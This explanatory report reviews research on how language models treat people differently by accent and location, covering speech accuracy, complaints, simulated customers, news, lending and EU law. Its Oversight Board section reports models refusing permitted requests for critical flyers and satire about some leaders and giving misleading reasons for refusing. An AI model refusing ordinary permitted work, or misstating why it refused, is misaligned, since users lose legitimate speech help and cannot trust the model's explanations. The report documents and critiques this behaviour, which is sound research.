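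Newer models can process a caller's speech directly. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 correctly answered 93.8% of spoken questions from speakers with a General American accent, 91.2% from speakers of Indian English and 88.1% from speakers with a Mandarin accent. The error rate for speakers with a Mandarin accent was nearly double the rate for those with a General American accent (11.9% compared with 6.2%). Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live showed almost the same pattern. People who speak English with a Mandarin accent usually learned it as a second language, so this gap is only partly about region.

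Other tests found smaller or less consistent effects when models had to give open-ended answers. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reports that models were almost equally polite to speakers of every accent but not always equally helpful. One model, LFM2-Audio, was most helpful to Southern British speakers and least helpful to Eastern European ones, while the gap for Qwen3-Omni was about a quarter as large. When a judging model picked the best and worst answers from each group, no accent differed significantly from American English. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found that speech models were affected more by the language of a question and the order of its options than by the speaker's demographic traits.

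Accent also matters in recruitment because some companies use AI to transcribe and analyse interview answers, as Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) describes. *VIBE* (2026) compared audio models on several tasks using recordings of real speakers. Its measure of how much answers varied by accent was lowest on average for reviewing job candidates (1.97) and highest for giving advice (8.25). This is mildly reassuring about interviews, but the figures come from only 24 speakers, and a small difference in scores could still change which candidate an employer picks from hundreds.

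### Complaints written with a model's help

Customers use language models too, more in some places than in others. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of the text a model had written or substantially changed in 687,241 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. The estimated share rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT's release to 15.3% in August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. The table gives estimates for some states from January to August 2024.

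| State | Complaints | Estimated share with a model's help (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 7,376 | 29.2 |
| Missouri | 16,807 | 26.9 |
| California | 157,056 | 17.4 |
| New York | 104,862 | 16.6 |
| Idaho | 1,651 | 3.8 |
| West Virginia | 2,010 | 2.6 |

West Virginia's figure is barely above 1.5%, the share that the method wrongly attributed to models before ChatGPT existed. Liang and colleagues caution that the extreme values all come from states with few complaints and may partly be noise. In a small state, a single business that files many similar complaints for its clients could also raise the figure. The difference between highly urban areas (18.2%) and other areas (10.9%) is based on far more data. Areas with fewer college graduates used models slightly more than other areas (19.9% against 17.4%), which is unusual for a new technology.

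These are differences in how people use a model, not in how the model treats them, so they are not geographic bias. They could still affect whose complaints succeed, because a model can help someone without legal training set out dates, amounts and demands clearly. If, hypothetically, 30% of complaints written with a model's help won compensation and 20% of the others did, the success rate would be 22.9% in Arkansas and 20.3% in West Virginia. Even a large advantage for each complaint would therefore produce a modest gap between these two states, which have the most different estimates of model use.

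The effect could also be reversed if companies learned to dismiss complaints that sound machine-written. Liang and colleagues say that more research is needed on whether using a model leads to better results for consumers. Their method can't answer this directly, because it estimates the share of model-assisted writing in a group of complaints without identifying which ones a model helped to write. In a randomised trial, researchers could offer writing help to some complainants and compare the outcomes.

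If a customer asks a model to polish a complaint written in regional language, the model will probably make the wording more standard, and another model may then score the complaint more accurately. But the company would learn less about how people in that region describe their problems, and complaints written without help would still be the hardest for models to interpret.

### Simulated customers

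Some companies seek feedback before a product exists by asking a model to play the customer. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, compared this method with 57 real surveys about personal care products. The 9,300 participants, all in the US, had rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy each product. The team included researchers from the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive.

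When GPT-4o gave ratings directly, it nearly always answered 3, while most people answered 4 or 5. Maier and colleagues therefore had the model write a sentence about whether it would buy a product, and compared that sentence with reference statements for each of the five ratings. The resulting ratings were spread much like people's ratings.

The researchers also tested whether the simulation ranked the products correctly. They scored its correlation with real participants as a percentage of the correlation between two halves of those participants. If the two halves correlated at 0.70, a simulation that correlated with real people at 0.63 would score 90%. GPT-4o reached about 90% with the new method. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, leaving out the simulated customers' age, income and other details made the spread of ratings slightly more realistic, but the score for ranking products fell from 92% to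 50%. As in the climate experiments, answers that look realistic can be a poor guide to what a company wants to know, in this case how customers rank its products.

The simulated customers reproduced differences by age and income fairly well, but differences between US regions less well. Region had little influence on either the real or the simulated ratings, so this result is weak evidence about places where tastes differ more. The surveys were all done in the US, so they can't establish whether the method would work in Nigeria or Japan, and the errors in simulated life satisfaction are a reason for caution. A company could test the method abroad by asking real customers in several countries to rate the same products, choosing products it expects to be popular in only some of those countries, and checking whether the simulation ranks them correctly for each country.

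## Audits of chatbots in use and the path from bias to harm

Most of the experiments so far tested models on tasks designed by researchers. Some newer audits come closer to everyday use by sending plain requests to commercial systems or by asking users what they have noticed.

### Requests to criticise a leader

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tests whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. The Board is a group of experts that reviews Meta's decisions about online content. Meta funds it through a trust but had no role in this research.

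In March 2026 the Board sent requests about ten places to ten models from six companies. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or don't enforce them. The requests concerned four targets in each place, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. Two prompts asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for material about violence. The Board ran each request five times and collected 13,524 answers. It counted a flyer as a refusal if the flyer praised its target or stayed neutral.

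The models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. They refused 41% of requests for opinions about either group, and nearly all requests about violence. The gap for flyers and limericks is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because the test covers only ten places. The Board estimates that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 27.

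The table gives the refusal rates for critical material that the Board reports for eight of the models.

| Model | Permissive places (%) | Restrictive places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 refused fairly often but treated the two groups almost equally, so its refusals are not evidence of geographic bias. Google's two models behaved very differently from each other, so the developer alone doesn't determine the result.

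China, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia had the highest refusal rates, according to CounterVortex's *AI chatbots shill for repressive regimes*. Taiwan came fifth, ahead of Turkey. The Board's figures for individual models imply an average refusal rate of about 24% for Taiwan and 11% for the other four permissive places. Some of those figures contradict the report's text, apparently because labels were swapped between the Gemini and DeepSeek models and between the two GPT models, but this would not change the averages.

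A country's own laws can't fully explain the refusals, because Taiwan protects political speech and Turkey punishes it. China's claim to Taiwan may make Taiwan look like a sensitive subject in the training text, but the Board did not test this.

The differences are clearest in requests for flyers about named leaders. The table gives the number of refusals in five attempts. A dash means the Board reports no figure.

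| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| King Sihamoni (Cambodia) | – | 5 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
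| King Charles III (UK) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump (US) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reasons models gave for refusing were often misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer about Erdoğan, saying it couldn't target "any political figure, regardless of country", yet it made all five flyers about Trump.

When models gave opinions, all 60 of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers about the Chinese authorities favoured them. Across the ten models, answers were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places, and 57% of the explanations for that advice mentioned risk. This advice may reflect concern for the user's safety more than support for the government.

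### How a refusal crosses borders

The Board sent its requests from Australia, mostly to servers in the US, and neither country bans this criticism. When a social media company complies with a Thai law, it can hide a post in Thailand and leave it visible elsewhere, but a refusal that a model learned in training isn't limited to one country. Someone in Brisbane who wants a flyer about the Thai king can get the same refusal as someone in Bangkok, and so can users of other companies' products that run on the model. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor describes this as possible "censorship-by-proxy" but stresses that the Board doesn't know the cause. The training text, later safety training and deliberate restrictions could all contribute.

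The flyer prompt also began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned, and did not mention Australia. A model could therefore have responded as if the user were in Thailand, where handing out the flyer might lead to prison. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation, but the difference could also arise because flyers are a call to action. Asking for a flyer for a protest outside the Thai embassy in Canberra would test whether models still refuse when the user is clearly somewhere safe.

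The Board tested the models through developer interfaces, with the cloud providers' extra content filters switched off. Consumer apps add their own instructions and filters, so their refusal rates could be higher or lower. All the prompts were in English, and the language of a prompt can also affect the answer. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, gives an example from research on state media by Waight and colleagues. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it replied that the answer depends on the definition of democracy.

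The Associated Press, for which Tang reported the story, asked several AI companies about the Board's findings and got no immediate reply. None appears to have responded publicly since.

### News for users in 18 countries

In *Using LLMs for News*, BhanuSree, Saidivya and colleagues tested chatbots the way ordinary people use them. They typed "Give me todays news" into ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity three times a day from 5 to 10 February 2026 and collected 972 answers. They used a virtual private network (VPN) to make each request appear to come from one of 18 countries, and private browser windows to limit personalisation.

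The researchers measured how local each answer was by averaging the distances from the user's apparent location to every place the answer mentioned, scaled from 0 (local) to 1 (distant). France scored 0.25 and Argentina 0.63. The researchers conclude that the chatbots gave users in the Southern Hemisphere news dominated by the Global North.

The distance measure can't support that conclusion, because it depends on where the user's country is as well as on which places the chatbot mentions. Suppose users in Paris and Buenos Aires receive the same answer, which mentions Berlin, Washington and Beijing. The average distance to those cities is about 5,100 km from Paris and 13,200 km from Buenos Aires, so the Argentine user's news would look far less local.

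A count of the countries mentioned is better evidence. The US dominated the answers in every location. India and Kenya also appeared often, while the UK and South Korea appeared rarely, so the pattern is not a simple division between North and South. The researchers report no statistical tests, and a single large story could affect much of a six-day sample.

The audit also lacks a benchmark for how much local news a user should get. The researchers could have compared each answer with the front pages of the main news sites in the user's country on the same day. If 70% of the stories on Argentine sites were about Argentina, but only 10% of the chatbots' stories were, the comparison would show a shortfall regardless of Argentina's location.

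All three chatbots sometimes replied in the local language even though the prompt was in English. The apparent location therefore reached the systems at least some of the time and changed their answers in a way any user would notice.

### What users notice

Users can't easily see most regional differences in chatbot answers. For *Myth, reality, or in between*, Wijewickrema (2026) emailed computing academics in 98 countries to ask whether they had seen geographic bias in ChatGPT. Wijewickrema concludes that most users perceive none, although respondents in East Asia and South America expressed more concern.

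Only 115 of the 5,518 people who received the email replied (2.1%). Six of the 20 regions had no respondents, including West, North and Central Africa. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), average agreement with the survey's statements, nearly all of them about bias, ranged from 2.98 in Southern Europe to 3.74 in East Asia and 3.76 in South America. An average near 3 may mean that people had no opinion, not that they saw no bias. Respondents rejected the suggestion that ChatGPT's answers were racially or religiously biased, but had some concerns about accuracy, relevance and stereotypes.

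The differences between regions were not statistically significant for any question. The survey may have included as few as three East Asian respondents, since they split evenly between three levels of chatbot use, at 33% each. The higher averages in East Asia and South America are a reason to survey more people there, but they are not evidence that the bias is worse in those regions.

Even an attentive user would struggle to detect a bias like the one the Board measured. If someone asks for five critical flyers and the model refuses at random 34% of the time, they have about a 45% chance of getting at most one refusal. At a refusal rate of 14%, that chance is about 85%. Many people facing the higher rate would therefore see as few refusals as most people facing the lower one. A user in Nairobi also rarely sees the answer that someone in London gets to the same question, and a loan applicant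 sees only the decision on their own application.

A single comparison can mislead too, because answers vary by chance. Wijewickrema asked ChatGPT 3.5 twice for each country's GDP and average rainfall, and got the same figure both times in 44 of 196 cases. A user who compared one answer about Ghana with one about France could mistake this variation for bias, or miss a real bias because of it.

Users still know things that auditors don't. A resident can tell that a recommended clinic has closed or that a phrase is insulting locally, and only users can report whether they acted on an answer. In the farming pilots, farmers reported that some of the information was incomplete or irrelevant. Such reports can't establish that one region gets worse answers than another, but they can help auditors decide what to test. Researchers could also show users the answers that people elsewhere received to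 the same question, so that users could judge differences they wouldn't otherwise see.

### From a biased answer to a loss

A biased model can lead to someone being denied a loan or a job only if an organisation or person uses it for the task, the bias remains in the finished product, someone relies on the answer, and a person or place is worse off as a result. Each step can greatly reduce the effect of the bias or leave it unchanged.

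In the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B denied an average of 12 more applications in 100 when the neighbourhood had more minority residents. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one lender in ten uses such a model, that loan officers overturn half of the extra denials, and that half of the applicants who are still rejected find a similar loan elsewhere. The number who lose a loan is then

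$$12 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.3$$

per 100 applicants. If every lender used the model and nobody checked it, the number would be 12, or 40 times as many. The experiment is compatible with both outcomes, because it measured only the 12.

The table shows how much of this path researchers have observed in six areas.

| Area | Use for the task | Bias in the product | Reliance on the answer | Loss because of place |
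|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage decisions | Unclear | Tested only in models | Assumed | Assumed |
| Company forecasts | Assumed | Tested only in models | Suggestive evidence | Assumed |
| Peer review | Observed | Tested only in models | Suggestive evidence | Not measured |
| Farming advice | Observed | No comparison of regions | Observed | Not measured |
| Political flyers | Assumed | Tested only in models | Assumed | Assumed |
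| News | Assumed | Tested, with a weak measure | Assumed | Assumed |

No row of the table is complete. The evidence on forecasts goes furthest towards linking a model's bias to human decisions, because of the shift among US-based analysts after ChatGPT's release, but the study did not trace any investor's loss to that shift. In farming, Wu relied on a chatbot and lost a sesame crop, but the case involved no geographic bias.

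Results from a bare model may not apply to a product built on it. Online search removed most of the gap between ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's share price forecasts, so an investor using an app with search might see a much smaller gap. A product can also add bias, for example by inserting the user's location into every prompt.

Some harms follow from bias in fewer steps. A story that puts every character with a Black African name in a township can harm a reader even if nobody makes a decision based on it. When a chatbot refuses to write a flyer, the user loses time immediately. But a refusal doesn't always prevent the speech, because the user could write the flyer themselves or switch to Grok 4 Fast, which refused none of the Board's requests for critical material.

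### No documented case so far

None of the studies described here identifies a person who lost a public service, loan, job or aid payment, or a town that lost visitors, because a language model treated their location differently. The evidence on tourism covers only recommendations, and the evidence on lending and hiring covers only simulated decisions.

This doesn't show that such losses are rare, because nearly all of these studies tested models and did not look for people who had been affected. A victim would also find it hard to come forward. A rejected applicant may not know that a model was involved, and would need to see how it treated a similar applicant elsewhere to know that location made the difference. A hotel that a chatbot never mentions gets no notice that it was left out.

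Organisations that use the models hold better evidence. A lender could compare approval rates by neighbourhood for applicants with similar finances, before and after it adopted a model, and check whether loan officers followed the model's recommendations. An aid agency could record each simulated estimate and compare it with a later household survey. If villages that the model had wrongly rated as satisfied received less help, the agency would have evidence for each step from bias to harm.

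### What the law requires

Article 10(4) of the EU's AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk AI system to take account of the geographical setting in which the system will operate, and of the behaviour and context found there, as far as its purpose requires. For example, a company selling a recruitment tool for use in Portugal could not rely only on American CVs if Portuguese qualifications and careers look different.

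This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it. This package of amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products, according to the law firm VdA.

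Annex III includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act*. A bank's tool for assessing mortgage applicants would therefore fall under Article 10(4), but a chatbot that summarises the news, recommends a holiday town, advises on weeds or declines to write a flyer generally would not. Much of the bias researchers have measured is in uses like these chatbots.

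Article 10(4) also regulates data rather than results, so a developer could collect suitable Portuguese data and still sell a tool that prefers applicants from Lisbon to equally qualified ones from the Alentejo, a poorer rural region. Another part of Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, which may make such checks easier.

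Older discrimination laws apply to lenders and employers whatever software they use, but many protect people by race or national origin and not by where they live. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, a rejected borrower would normally have to connect the treatment of a neighbourhood to a protected characteristic. France's Labour Code, by contrast, explicitly prohibits discrimination at work based on place of residence.

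For political speech, the Oversight Board relies on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out what companies should do but are not legally binding. The Board wants AI companies to publish government requests that affect their models' output, and to tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer and which country imposed it. It cannot formally require the companies it tested to do either, as Engadget reports in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.
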